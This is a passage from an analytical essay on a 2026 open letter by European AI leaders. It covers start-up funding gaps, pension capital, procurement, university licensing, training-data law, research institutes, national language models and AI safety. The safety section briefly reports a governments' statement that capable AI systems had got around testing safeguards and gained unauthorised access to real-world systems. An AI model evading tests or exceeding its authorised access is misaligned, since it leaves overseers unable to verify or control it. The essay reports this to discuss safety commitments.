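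| Breakout | $6.6 billion | $18.1 billion | 2.7 |
| Late | $11.6 billion | $141 billion | 12 |

Going by these figures, Europeans can start AI companies almost as easily as Americans can, but they find far less money once a company needs hundreds of millions. A few giant deals inflate the American total. OpenAI alone announced a $40 billion round in 2025, and without it the late-stage ratio would be closer to 9. The European total also overstates what EU companies raised, because about a third of it, $7.1 billion, went to companies in London, which is outside the EU.

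The European figures have improved since. Krudy's *Sequoia's London Exit Not a Sign US Investors Are Souring on Europe* cites PitchBook data from November 2026 showing that European start-ups had raised $58.7 billion of venture capital so far that year. AI companies received 68% of it, or about $40 billion, compared with Dealroom's figure of $21.8 billion for all of 2025. The two firms count differently, but a rise that large is hard to explain by the difference in method alone.

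American firms provided 70% of the 2026 funding, so most European start-ups can now get American capital without moving. This weakens the signatories' claim that companies are "forced" to look across the Atlantic for capital, but strengthens their concern about who ends up owning the companies. Atomico's *State of European Tech 2025* (2025) attributes the pull of the United States to a lack of growth capital. Atomico has an interest in this explanation because it is a European venture investor and would help to manage any new money.

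### ElevenLabs

ElevenLabs shows how hard it is to give a successful start-up one nationality. Mati Staniszewski, who signed the letter, founded the company with Piotr Dąbkowski in 2022. Both are Polish. The World Economic Forum's *ElevenLabs* page lists the company's headquarters as the United States, where the parent company is registered, while Dealroom and Prosus count it among London's companies.

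Two European funds, Credo Ventures in Prague and Concept Ventures in London, led the first investment in ElevenLabs, which was $2 million. American investors led the large rounds that followed. In February 2026 the company raised $500 million in a round led by Sequoia Capital of California, which also took a seat on the board (ElevenLabs, 2026). SiliconANGLE's *ElevenLabs adds high-profile investors after annualized revenue tops $500M* (2026) lists Nvidia's investment fund, BlackRock and Wellington Management among its other owners.

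The company received its first Polish institutional investment only in June 2026. Vinci, part of the Polish state development bank's group, invested $11 million, according to Vinci's law firm, Greenberg Traurig (2026). The company was then worth $11 billion, so the stake is about 0.1%.

Pulse 2.0's *ElevenLabs* puts the company's staff at 530 people in more than 50 countries. ElevenLabs has offices in Warsaw, London, Dublin, Berlin and Paris, and in nine cities outside Europe. It doesn't publish how many people work in each, so outsiders can't tell how much of the company Europe has lost.

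A larger European fund might have led the 2026 round and kept more of the future profit in Europe, but it could not have prevented the American registration, which came first. The 28th regime might have prevented it, if the regime had existed in 2022 and American investors had been willing to accept it.

### Can pension savings fill the gap?

Dealroom and Prosus estimate that European pension funds put about 0.12% of their assets into venture and growth capital, compared with 5% for American university endowments. Large American public pension funds commonly hold more than a tenth of their assets in private equity, a broader category that includes venture capital. The comparison is loose, but different definitions can't explain such a large gap.

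Part of the reason is how Europeans save for old age. In most EU countries, today's workers pay for today's pensions through the state, so the system doesn't build up a large fund to invest. Draghi's report put EU pension assets at 32% of GDP in 2022, against 142% in the United States. The Netherlands, Denmark and Sweden have large pension funds, while Poland, Italy and Germany have comparatively little to invest. European households also keep about €10 trillion in bank deposits, which pension funds cannot invest.

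Rules matter more for insurers. If an insurer buys €100 of unlisted shares, EU law generally makes it hold about €49 of its own capital against losses, before any allowance for diversification. For shares that qualify as long-term investments, the requirement is €22. Revised rules that apply from January 2027 make it easier for shares to qualify.

Pension funds face fewer hard limits under EU law, which mainly requires them to invest prudently, but habit and cost hold them back from venture funds. These funds typically charge 2% a year plus a fifth of the profits, which is difficult for trustees to defend when members compare fees. A pension fund with €2 billion investing half a percent in start-ups would have €10 million to place, too little to justify hiring a specialist team. For a fund with €500 billion, a €10 million investment is too small to be worth its managers' time.

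American history suggests that changing investment rules can increase funding for start-ups. Until 1979, many American pension managers avoided start-ups because they feared that a single failure would expose them to lawsuits. The Labor Department then clarified that a risky investment could be prudent as part of a diversified portfolio. In 1978, investors committed about $0.4 billion to new venture funds, 15% of it from pension funds. In 1986, they committed more than $4 billion, over half of it from pension funds. A 1978 cut in capital gains tax also contributed to the increase.

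The French government persuaded large insurers and other institutions to promise about €6 billion to technology funds between 2020 and 2022, without legally requiring it, and then organised a second round. The European Investment Bank uses a fund of funds, the European Tech Champions Initiative, which pools the bank's money with that of six governments and backs venture funds of around €1 billion or more. Pooling avoids the problem of size, because the combined fund can afford the specialists.

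Dealroom and Prosus calculate that raising the 0.12% to 3% would release €100 billion and close the gap with the United States. That amount is correct only if pension assets are about €3.5 trillion. Elsewhere they use €13 trillion, which would give about €370 billion. Even the smaller amount would not come "overnight", as they claim it would, because venture funds call in investors' money over several years. €100 billion might mean €20 billion a year, or about $24 billion. If all of that went to late-stage AI companies, it would cover less than a fifth of the 2025 gap with the United States. But it would also roughly triple what those companies raised in Europe that year, so the change is still worth trying.

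Moving pension money into start-ups could leave savers with less. Suppose a worker has €50,000 in a pension fund that moves 3% of it, or €1,500, from listed shares to start-ups. If listed shares earn 6% a year and the start-ups earn 0.5%, she will have about €1,100 less after ten years, out of a pot of nearly €90,000. CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, earned roughly 0.5% a year on its venture capital over the two decades to 2020. The best venture funds do far better, but they can choose their investors and may turn away a European pension fund that is new to the field.

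One saver can bear a loss of that size. The danger is that governments start choosing the investments, because a minister who wants a national AI champion is a poor judge of whether its shares are worth the price. The signatories ask the EU to "mobilize" savings but don't say whether funds should be allowed, encouraged or obliged to invest. Removing obstacles would be easy to defend, but obliging funds to invest would make savers pay for industrial policy and might push up the price of the few good companies on offer.

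The signatories want the EU to complete its single market for capital, which has been an official goal since 2015. Under this plan, now called the savings and investments union, the EU has simplified the paperwork for listing shares and agreed on a common database of company information. The European Court of Auditors judged in 2020 that many early measures were too modest to have much effect. Insolvency law, taxes and most supervision remain national. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving supervision of the most important market operators to an EU authority. Luxembourg and Ireland, which have large fund industries, have long resisted such a move.

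Like the open letter, DIGITALEUROPE's *75 European CEOs call for urgent EU tech investment* (2026) asks for a completed capital market. A smaller step, the Commission's planned Scaleup Europe Fund, may come sooner. Science|Business reports that the fund will make investments of up to €100 million. The maximum would have covered about a quarter of the ElevenLabs funding round in February.

### Governments as customers

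A customer's order can help a young company more than a grant of the same size. The founders give up no shares, they learn what users need, and they can show the next customer a product that works. EU public bodies spend around 14% of the region's GDP on purchases, so even a tiny share of that would be a lot of money for AI start-ups.

Sabrina Howell and colleagues studied small companies that won US Air Force development contracts. When the Air Force let companies propose whatever they thought useful, the winners became more likely to raise venture capital and to win later military contracts. When officials specified in advance what they wanted, winning had no measurable effect on either. So the design of the contract matters at least as much as the supplier's nationality, which is the only one of the two that the signatories discuss.

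EU law requires public buyers to treat bidders from all member states equally, so a Polish ministry can't prefer a firm just because it is Polish. Preferring European firms to American ones conflicts with the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement, in which the EU, the United States and some 20 other parties promise not to discriminate against one another's suppliers in covered contracts. For central governments, the agreement covers contracts worth about €140,000 or more. China has not joined, and the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that bidders from countries without such an agreement with the EU have no right to equal treatment. A European buyer can therefore turn away a Chinese AI company much more easily than an American one.

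American companies also sell to European governments through subsidiaries in Ireland or Luxembourg, which are legally European companies. A rule to exclude these subsidiaries would have to be based on who controls the supplier.

Public buyers have more freedom in some areas. The trade agreement has a national security exception, which could cover an AI system for an army but almost certainly not one that answers questions about parking permits. EU procurement law also exempts many research and development contracts, so a group of hospitals could pay three European start-ups to develop a tool for reading X-rays and test all three versions. The normal rules apply again once the hospitals want to order the finished product in quantity.

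The Commission has already begun to steer the EU's own IT spending towards European providers. In October 2025 it opened a tender for up to €180 million of cloud services over six years. It scored bidders on sovereignty, including who controls the provider and whether a foreign law could force it to hand over data. American companies score badly, although the tender doesn't exclude them by name, because a 2018 US law lets American authorities demand data from them wherever they store it.

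The sum is only €30 million a year for all the winners together, while ElevenLabs alone has annualised revenue of more than $500 million. Through its own IT budgets, the EU can be a respectable reference customer for a start-up, but only national governments, hospitals and cities buy enough to change an industry.

The Commission's 2026 Tech Sovereignty Package is aimed partly at those buyers. Alongside a second Chips Act, it contains its main measure for AI, the Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission designed to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and to give public bodies a common policy for buying cloud services. With a common policy, each city would not have to decide for itself how much foreign control to accept for which data. But the policy could not cancel the trade agreement, so any preference for European suppliers would have to rest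 on security or on neutral-sounding criteria like those the Commission used in its own tender.

**What EuroStack asks.** EuroStack, a group of companies, wants to go further. In March 2025 more than 90 of them, including Airbus and the Swiss email provider Proton, asked for a requirement that public bodies "buy European" and for a sovereign fund for chips, cloud services and quantum computing (Nover, *Europe's biggest companies want to "Buy European"*). They warned that Europe's dependence on foreign technology would be almost complete in less than three years. EuroStack's *European Industry Calls for Strong Commitment to Sovereign Digital Infrastructure* says AI is not the only way to close the gap with competitors. Its members want to connect Europe's existing data centres and software and get more people to use them. The54's signatories put AI first, so the two groups would compete for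 some of the same money even though they agree on procurement.

Amanda Brock, head of the open-source organisation OpenUK, told The Stack that a separate European set of software could split the open-source projects everyone relies on. Programmers in many countries improve these projects together, and a purely European version would lose part of that work. Her warning applies more to a rule about who wrote the code than to one about who runs the servers.

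Preferences for domestic suppliers also tend to cost money. Bombardini and colleagues estimated that each job created by "Buy American" rules costs more than $100,000. Sometimes the domestic alternative is cheaper. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein expects to save about €15 million a year in licence fees by replacing Microsoft's office programs with open-source ones. But in frontier AI, where American models lead, a ministry that had to buy European would often get a weaker product, and its staff might quietly keep using the American one.

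France has already tried to create domestic champions in cloud computing. In 2012 the state committed €75 million to each of two new companies, Cloudwatt and Numergy. Neither found enough customers, and both have disappeared. Octave Klaba's OVH, which got none of that money, grew into the largest European cloud company. This is an argument against letting officials choose which companies to back, and a fairly good one for the signatories' proposal to give companies orders instead of capital.

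American retaliation is a realistic risk. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies in a dispute about EU digital rules, and named Mistral as a possible target. Access to the American market matters more to European AI companies than sales to European ministries do to American ones, so a broad "buy European" duty could hurt the companies it was meant to help. A narrow duty for sensitive data would be easier to justify under the trade agreement and would give Washington less reason to retaliate.

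### The university's share

In most European countries, a university owns what its researchers invent, which is why the signatories ask for "flexible IP licensing". The university can let a start-up use a patent in return for fees, a percentage of sales, shares in the company or a mix of these.

Suppose the invented X-ray start-up from Kraków grew out of a university laboratory. It raises money three times, and each time new investors get 20% of the company. The table shows who owns what afterwards. In the last row, a contract keeps the university's 25% from shrinking when new investors come in.

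| University's terms | University at the end | Founders at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, shrinks with each round | 2.6% | 48.6% |
| 25%, shrinks with each round | 12.8% | 38.4% |
| 25%, protected | 25% | 29.6% |

With three founders, each would own about 16% on the first terms and less than 10% on the last. On the last terms, an investor sees founders who may leave for a well-paid job and a large shareholder that will never put in more money or do any work. The protection also reduces earlier investors' stakes, because they absorb some of the dilution that the university avoids. Some investors decline to invest on such terms. Others ask the founders to renegotiate, which can take months that a young AI company doesn't have.

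Norway provides rare evidence on whether researchers respond to the size of their share. Until 2003, Norwegian professors owned their inventions. A reform then gave universities the rights and about two-thirds of the income. Hvide and Jones found that patents and new companies from university researchers both fell by about half. The reform changed the researcher's share much more than a typical negotiation does, but the size of the response strongly suggests that founders take their share into account.

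Universities answer that the public paid for the laboratory and should get something back. This is reasonable when an invention took years of costly experiments and the patent is the company's main asset. An independent review for the British government in 2023 therefore recommended that universities take 10–25% of life-science companies and 10% or less of software companies. Standard terms like these would cost little, and a university could adopt them without waiting for Brussels.

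The reform would have a modest effect on AI. Many AI start-ups use published research and code that anyone may copy, so they need no licence. ElevenLabs and Lovable did not grow out of university patents. The reform would matter more for companies in robotics, chips or medical AI.

### Whose data may developers use?

The signatories ask for legal certainty about the reuse of publicly available data. The uncertainty comes from both copyright and data protection law, which can apply even to data that anyone can access. For example, copyright can restrict the reuse of a newspaper article on a public website, and data protection law can restrict the reuse of a stranger's holiday photo.

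**Copyright.** A 2019 EU directive lets research organisations copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them by computer. Companies may do the same unless the owner has reserved that right, which for online works must be done in machine-readable form. Lawmakers wrote these rules before today's chatbots existed, and courts are still deciding how they apply. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI because its models had memorised song lyrics and could reproduce them. A month later a Hamburg appeal court sided with LAION, a non-profit that had collected links to billions of images for training. The rulings can both stand because the first concerned what a model retains and the second how the material was collected, but a start-up that does both has reason to worry. A Hungarian publisher's case against Google has brought related questions before the EU's Court of Justice.

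AI developers want a broad right to train on copyrighted work. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Spotify's Daniel Ek and others warned in a 2024 letter that AI companies would go elsewhere because of "inconsistent regulatory decision making", as the law firm Pinsent Masons reported. Writers reply that a clear duty for developers to ask permission and pay would provide just as much certainty. They object to having to opt out, because a novelist cannot attach a machine-readable notice to a pirated copy on somebody else's website. In March 2026 the European Parliament sided with them and called for fair payment.

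Paying for books would be harder for small developers than for large ones. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay American authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, for pirated copies in its collection. At that price, 10,000 books would cost a start-up $30 million. A rich American laboratory can afford that, but most of the companies that the signatories want to help cannot. A collective licence with fees based on each developer's revenue would protect small companies and still pay authors. The settlement also shows that American law is less permissive than Europeans sometimes assume, although the judge did accept training on lawfully bought books.

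**Privacy.** The GDPR protects personal data even when it is public. Developers need a legal basis to use it, and most rely on "legitimate interest", which requires weighing their interests against those of the people concerned. Europe's data-protection authorities agreed in December 2024 that legitimate interest can justify training AI, but only case by case. In May 2025 a court in Cologne allowed Meta to train on public posts from Facebook and Instagram. The Commission's proposal to relax the privacy rules for AI would move closer to a general permission.

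Privacy advocates object that people who posted a photo ten years ago never agreed to its use in training AI, and that nobody can reliably remove one person's data from a trained model. They can point to Clearview AI, an American company that collected billions of public photos and sold a face-search service to the police. The Dutch data protection authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Anyone proposing a law that lets companies reuse anything public would have to explain why it wouldn't also permit Clearview's service.

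Some of what the signatories want raises neither problem. Court rulings, parliamentary debates, maps and weather records often belong to public bodies, and governments can publish most of them in usable formats once they remove personal details. For models in Polish or Estonian, where good text is scarce, these collections could help more than another change to copyright law.

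## Would flagship institutes keep AI researchers in Europe?

Flagship institutes would probably keep some AI researchers in Europe. The ELLIS Institutes, which the signatories name as their model, have recruited well on small budgets, and more institutes like them would give good researchers a reason to stay or return. They would do less for people who mainly want more money or who want to train the largest models, because no European institute has enough chips for such training.

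The 54 ask for "heavily funded, elite centers of gravity". Their chapter on simpler rules says research institutions should be able to compete for talent "free from rigid structural barriers". They don't list the barriers, but public pay scales are an obvious one. A German full professor earns a basic salary of about €100,000 a year, while Anthropic advertised research jobs at more than $300,000 in 2025, not counting shares.

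### How ELLIS works

ELLIS began in 2018 with an open letter of its own. Fudzilla's *AI boffins create a European superhub* describes the original plan for major centres in a handful of countries, each employing hundreds of people. ELLIS's founders were thinking of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which European governments created after the Second World War partly to stop physicists leaving for the United States.

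A looser network came first. Research groups at existing universities became ELLIS "units", and PhD students could have supervisors in two countries. The first institute did not open until 2023, in Tübingen in south-west Germany. According to Cyber Valley's *First ELLIS Institute in Tübingen gets go-ahead*, the Hector Foundation is paying €100 million over ten years and the state of Baden-Württemberg another €25 million. The foundation's money comes from Hans-Werner Hector, a co-founder of the software company SAP.

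The signatories call ELLIS a proven model but want to fund it differently, with money from the EU and its member states, which could affect recruitment. ELLIS Institute Tübingen is a non-profit company, and its *Principal Investigator Positions (m/f/d) as Hector Endowed Fellows* presents its "globally competitive" packages as a benefit of private funding. Publicly funded institutes usually have to follow public pay rules unless governments exempt them.

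Group leaders get six-year posts, full academic freedom and money for staff and equipment, and they don't have to teach. For job security beyond six years, they still depend on the public sector, through joint posts at the neighbouring Max Planck Institute or, for senior people, the University of Tübingen.

The Tübingen institute's budget is €12.5 million a year. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *First Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen gGmbH* (2023) reports a plan for up to 15 groups, which would leave each with about €830,000 a year. Ten such institutes would cost €875 million over a seven-year budget, or about half a percent of the research programme in the Irish draft. This is one of the cheaper proposals in the letter, as long as the chips are supplied separately. Tübingen's yearly budget would buy only about 300 advanced AI chips with their servers,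 leaving no money for staff.

Of the best-known signatories, only Schölkopf works at an ELLIS Institute. Hochreiter heads the unit in Linz, and Welling helped to found the network.

### What Tübingen and Finland have achieved

The ELLIS Institute Tübingen started with four group leaders in autumn 2023 and has since hired several more. At least two of them, Jonas Geiping and Konstantin Rusch, came from American universities. The institute lists 48 papers at NeurIPS 2026, one of the field's main conferences, which is a lot for its size.

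Two of its group leaders co-founded companies in the summer of 2026. Wieland Brendel's Ontic Labs, which works on AI for robots and other machines, won €3 million from SPRIND, the German government's agency for breakthrough innovation. Maksym Andriushchenko co-founded Exponential Security Labs. The companies show that the institute's researchers are willing to start businesses in Europe, but both are only a few months old, so it is too early to tell whether they can grow there.

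It is hard to say how much of this is due to the institute, because anyone who joins it also gets colleagues at the Tübingen AI Center next door. The state and federal governments fund the center, which has more than 300 scientists in 33 groups by the University of Tübingen's count. Recruiting researchers to an identical institute in a city without those colleagues would be harder.

The second institute, in Finland, has no single campus. Aalto University's *Finland is strongly investing in AI and establishing an ELLIS Institute* describes a mix of public and private funding and access to LUMI, one of Europe's fastest supercomputers. The first call for group leaders drew 360 applications and filled nine posts (Aalto University, *ELLIS Institute Finland welcomes 9 new professors as principal investigators*). By the end of its first year the institute had hired ten researchers, who are also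 professors at six Finnish universities, and it aims to add about 200 people within a few years (HIIT, *ELLIS Institute Finland is launching machine learning fundamentals out of the lab*).

Forty applicants for each post is good evidence that researchers want jobs like these, but weaker evidence that the jobs keep them in Europe, since an applicant from Stockholm or Munich might have stayed anyway. To measure the effect, somebody would have to track where the unsuccessful applicants went.

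### Where do European AI researchers go?

Kiorri (2026) writes in *The AI brain drain* that most AI researchers who leave go to the United States, Britain or the Gulf. It is less clear how many leave.

The best-known count, by the American think tank MacroPolo, compares where researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS studied as undergraduates with where they worked at the time of the count. In the 2019 edition, about 18% had studied in Europe but only about 10% worked there. By 2022 both shares were around 12%, partly because far more authors came from China. The shares can be equal even if people leave Europe, because arrivals can replace them. The count also misses anyone at a company that has stopped publishing, where many of the best-paid researchers work.

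Newer data looks even better for some countries. Science|Business' *Germany, Netherlands and Italy gain AI researchers, France loses out* reports figures for 2025 from the Berlin think tank Interface. The number of AI researchers and engineers grew by 65% in Germany (to more than 17,000), 87% in the Netherlands and 117% in Italy. More tech workers now move from the United States to Europe than the other way.

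Germany's 65% growth means almost 7,000 additional people in one year. Some of them probably didn't move, and only changed their job title from data scientist to AI engineer. But that can't explain why France lost people in a year when it had Europe's best-known model developer. Both countries had already set up national AI institutes, so institutes alone can't explain why one gained people and the other lost them.

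There may be more researchers to win back. Bruegel's *How much research talent could Europe grab* (2025) estimates that up to a fifth of researchers at top American universities, across all fields, previously studied in Europe. It also cites a *Nature* poll in which three-quarters of respondents in the United States were considering leaving. The poll may overstate how many will leave, because readers chose whether to answer it and people often consider a move without making one.

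The signatories object to Europeans working for foreign companies, which many do without leaving Europe. OpenAI opened an office in Zurich in 2024 by hiring three researchers from Google DeepMind there, and Meta hired all three the following year. In migration statistics, these people count as a success for Europe because they haven't left.

### Pay, colleagues, publishing and chips

Few studies of why scientists move abroad are about AI, but older ones are still useful. Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva used patent records to follow inventors across eight countries as tax rates changed. When the most productive inventors could keep 10% more of their income in a country, the number of foreign ones there rose by about 10%, and the number of domestic ones by only 0.3%. Pay therefore seems to matter a great deal for attracting foreign inventors but very little for keeping domestic ones.

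But the tax changes in that study were small compared with the pay gap in AI. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Meta had offered one young researcher, Matt Deitke, about $250 million (roughly €210 million) over four years. That is far more than the Tübingen institute will spend on everyone in ten years. No public institute can match such an offer, but very few people receive one.

Scientists also move for colleagues. Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan surveyed more than 17,000 scientists in 16 countries, without selecting for work on AI. Those who had moved abroad gave career prospects and outstanding colleagues as their main reasons, while those who had returned home mostly did so for their families. An institute that gathers 15 strong groups in one town directly addresses the first two reasons, but it can help with the third only by having a job open when a researcher wants to return.

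Scott Stern compared the job offers that each of a group of biologists received just after finishing their doctorates. Jobs that let them publish paid about 25% less, so many scientists evidently accept a lower salary for the freedom to publish. This freedom is the biggest advantage an ELLIS Institute has over companies that keep their methods secret. But accepting 25% less is a much smaller sacrifice than accepting a third of what a company offers.

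The evidence on compute is mixed. Musser and colleagues surveyed more than 400 AI researchers in the United States in 2022, before the chatbot boom, and found that more of them felt held back by a shortage of skilled people than by a shortage of compute. In 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues asked 50 academics at 35 institutions what compute they had, and most could use no more than eight chips at a time. Eight chips are enough to do excellent theory or study a model someone else has trained, but not to train a large one.

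Keeping AI researchers in Europe doesn't guarantee that Europe will benefit from their work. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) follows scientists with American doctorates, using data from 1980 to 2024. After they emigrated, the American share of patent citations to their work fell from 70% to 50%, but it was still five times the share of the country they had moved to. If where companies are also matters more than where researchers are in Europe's case, a discovery in Tübingen may well make more money in California, which is an argument for fixing the shortage of growth capital as well.

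### One centre or many?

The signatories use the plural "institutions", which suggests several sites. One signatory, Yann LeCun, has also backed a rival design by signing *A Manifesto for the creation of a European Center for AI* (2025). Pierluigi Contucci and the Nobel laureate physicist Giorgio Parisi initiated the manifesto. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, also signed it.

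People usually call this idea a "CERN for AI", though they mean different things by it. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) presents Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens's version, a publicly governed centre with its own treaty, like CERN's. A treaty would protect the centre from the seven-year budget cycle and could include Britain and Switzerland. But every country that joined would have to ratify it, which takes years.

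Hoos and Irgens lead CAIRNE, a research network that began in 2018 as CLAIRE with a letter from 600 experts. Another letter had launched the ELLIS network a few months earlier that year, and researchers founded both networks in response to fragmentation in Europe. CLAIRE's *AI made in Europe* argues that European investment has mostly failed because governments spread modest sums over many projects and hoped that coordination would make up for the small amounts.

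The Centre for Future Generations' *The RAISE trilemma* argues for one centre on technical grounds. Training a frontier model takes a team that can change course within days and run very large clusters as one machine, which a network of institutes with separate employers cannot do. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, the same think tank estimates that such a centre would have needed about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips (each with two AI processors), at no more than five sites, to compete with leading companies by 2026. That would be around a million H100-equivalents, more than the whole EU has now.

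| Project | Cost |
|---|---|
| ELLIS Institute Tübingen | €12.5 million a year |
| RAISE, the Commission's pilot | €107 million in total |
| CERN | well over €1 billion a year |
| 200,000 superchips at $60,000–70,000 each | €10–12 billion, before buildings and power |

Two differences weaken the comparison with CERN. Physicists who want to work with the most powerful collider have to go to Geneva because no company builds one, whereas AI researchers who want the largest cluster can go to several companies, all of which pay better. CERN can also use a collider for decades, while AI chips are out of date within a few years, so governments would have to keep agreeing to pay for new ones.

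A network lets people stay near their families and universities, can begin with existing groups, and avoids a dispute among 27 governments over the site. ELLIS suits researchers who want to publish and supervise students. But if the signatories want Europe "to build the next generation of AI right here at home", ELLIS was never equipped to do that.

### What the Commission has started

The Commission launched RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, in November 2025. It is a virtual institute that pools money, data and computing time but has no laboratory of its own. EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025) nevertheless calls it a "CERN for AI".

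The pilot gets €107 million from the current research programme, and another €600 million is to pay for scientists' access to AI gigafactories, according to CEPIS's *EU Launches €107 Million RAISE Pilot to Boost AI-Driven Scientific Research*. Much of the effort goes into using AI in other sciences. The part closest to the signatories' demand is "Science for AI", a project in which leading institutes would jointly run research and supervise PhD students. CORDIS's *Apply AI* says the project should function as a distributed "European AI Institute".

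DevelopmentAid's *Apply AI* shows that the budget is €17 million. If ten institutes shared that over four years, each would get €425,000 a year, about half of what one research group in Tübingen has. That would pay for a few doctoral students and some travel.

RAISE has moved slowly. It was still in its pilot phase in June 2026, when the Commission began looking for members of a scientific advisory board, with applications open until September (ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026)). Its expansion depends on the 2028–2034 budget (European Commission's *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe*). The signatories could therefore get much of what they want by asking leaders to enlarge RAISE, which the letter doesn't mention.

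More money wouldn't solve every problem. The Centre for Future Generations expects that key decisions will need the support of at least 14 member states. It also points out that governments and companies will control more than 83% of the computing time at the gigafactories. At a site with 100,000 chips, that would leave the equivalent of at most 17,000. This is a lot by academic standards, but scientists from 27 countries would have to share it. The think tank advises the Commission to choose between helping academics, funding risky projects as SPRIND does, and building a frontier laboratory, because RAISE is too small and slow to do all three.

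### Thirty-five national models

Sankowski complains of duplicated research networks as well as national silos. The 35 national language models in Kostanic's headline outnumber the EU's 27 member states, so the count must include several models from some countries, or models from outside the EU. Poland alone has at least two, Bielik and the government-backed PLLuM. The figure is best read as "dozens", since the total could be 25 or 45 depending on whether one counts regional languages, new versions and models built on someone else's.

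The headline suggests that Europe wasted on 35 small models what it could have spent on one great one. The arithmetic doesn't support this. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations needed to train a model at six times its parameters times its training tokens, which are the words and word fragments it learns from. Bielik's makers took an open model from Mistral, enlarged it to 11 billion parameters and trained it further on about 400 billion tokens:

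6 × 11 billion × 400 billion ≈ 2.6 × 10²² operations

Training 35 models of that size would take about 9 × 10²³ operations in total. That is less than a tenth of the 10²⁵ threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is very capable and may pose systemic risks. A few national models are much bigger. Switzerland's Apertus, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is still below the threshold. Merging the projects would avoid some duplicated work on data and software and, above all, save skilled people's time, but it would not produce a frontier model.

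Most of these teams wanted instead to serve languages that large commercial models handle less well. Developers of those models train them mainly on English, and their software often splits text in other languages into more tokens. Petrov and colleagues found that the same text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Customers usually pay by the token, so speakers of these languages pay more for the same answer and wait longer for it. A team that designs its model for Greek or Latvian can avoid this.

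The other reason is control. A Polish ministry can run Bielik on its own servers, so citizens' files stay there and no foreign company can withdraw or change the model. A ministry could do the same with an open Chinese or American model, but it would know less about the training data. The language argument is getting weaker for Polish, which the best American models now write very well. It remains stronger for Basque or Maltese, which have little text to train on and offer large companies little profit.

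Institutes and companies from several countries, including the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, are also pooling their work in OpenEuroLLM, a project to build open models for European languages with a budget of about €37 million. Its first model, Prelude 9B, appeared in December 2026, according to Inside IT's *Europa lanciert erstes KI-Sprachmodell* (2026). It has about 9 billion parameters, slightly fewer than Bielik.

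## Does trying to catch up conflict with making AI safe?

Trying to catch up conflicts with making AI safe in two ways. A European developer close to the frontier would give its rivals another reason to hurry, and a broad cut to digital law could weaken the rules for the most capable models. Many of the letter's proposals, such as a single company form or a common approach to stock options, have almost no bearing on safety. Public compute and independent institutes could make AI safer, but only under conditions that the signatories leave out of those proposals.

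### What the signatories write about safety

The word "safety" appears once in the first four chapters of The54's letter, where the signatories write that Europe must always protect human safety and fundamental rights. They add in the second chapter that opening up data should not compromise privacy or security. The four chapters don't cover testing models before release, reporting accidents or keeping control of systems that act on their own. According to IO+'s summary, the yearly targets in the fifth chapter don't include safety either.

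A letter about competitiveness doesn't have to cover everything, and 59 people might have struggled to agree on more. LeCun, for one, has long dismissed the fear that AI could escape human control. But many of the leaders they addressed had spent the autumn discussing that fear.

### What governments had already promised

On 21 September, von der Leyen and leaders and ministers from 20 countries signed a statement, published on the President of the Republic of Finland's page *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They wrote that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. A day later, Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) put the number of countries at 21.

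The signers want companies to adopt mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model's capabilities cross certain thresholds.

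The statement isn't binding and has no deadline. Only a law can make a test mandatory, and none of the signers promised to pass such a law. At least eight EU countries took part, including Germany and Spain. Macron and Tusk were not on the Finnish list, nor were the United States and China.

EU law already covers part of this. The AI Act requires developers of models that may pose systemic risks to evaluate them, reduce those risks and report serious incidents, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply. But the Act lets developers run the tests themselves. The provisions for outside evaluators are mainly in a voluntary code of practice, so the September signers went further than EU law on independent testing.

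The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, at a meeting Macron hosted. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine countries and nine companies. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined, and Sakana AI of Japan was no longer listed.

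The companies promised to disclose what their models can do and what risks they know of, and to have mechanisms to shut a model down, including during training and internal use. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and recognised a need for clear rules on who is liable for large-scale damage. All of them agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format.

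The promise on outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that gives outsiders very little access today could continue to do so and still claim to be keeping the promise. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth, and also notes that it sets no shared risk limits. Google and Meta didn't sign the declaration.

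### Does Europe need its own frontier AI to have a say?

In June 2026 the US government used its national security powers to make Anthropic suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Daniel Abbou, who chairs the European AI Forum, an association of AI industry groups, called the suspension the reckoning for years of hesitation. He argued that AI is strategic infrastructure and that "those who do not control it will be controlled by it." Sankowski, who complains about national silos, takes the same side.

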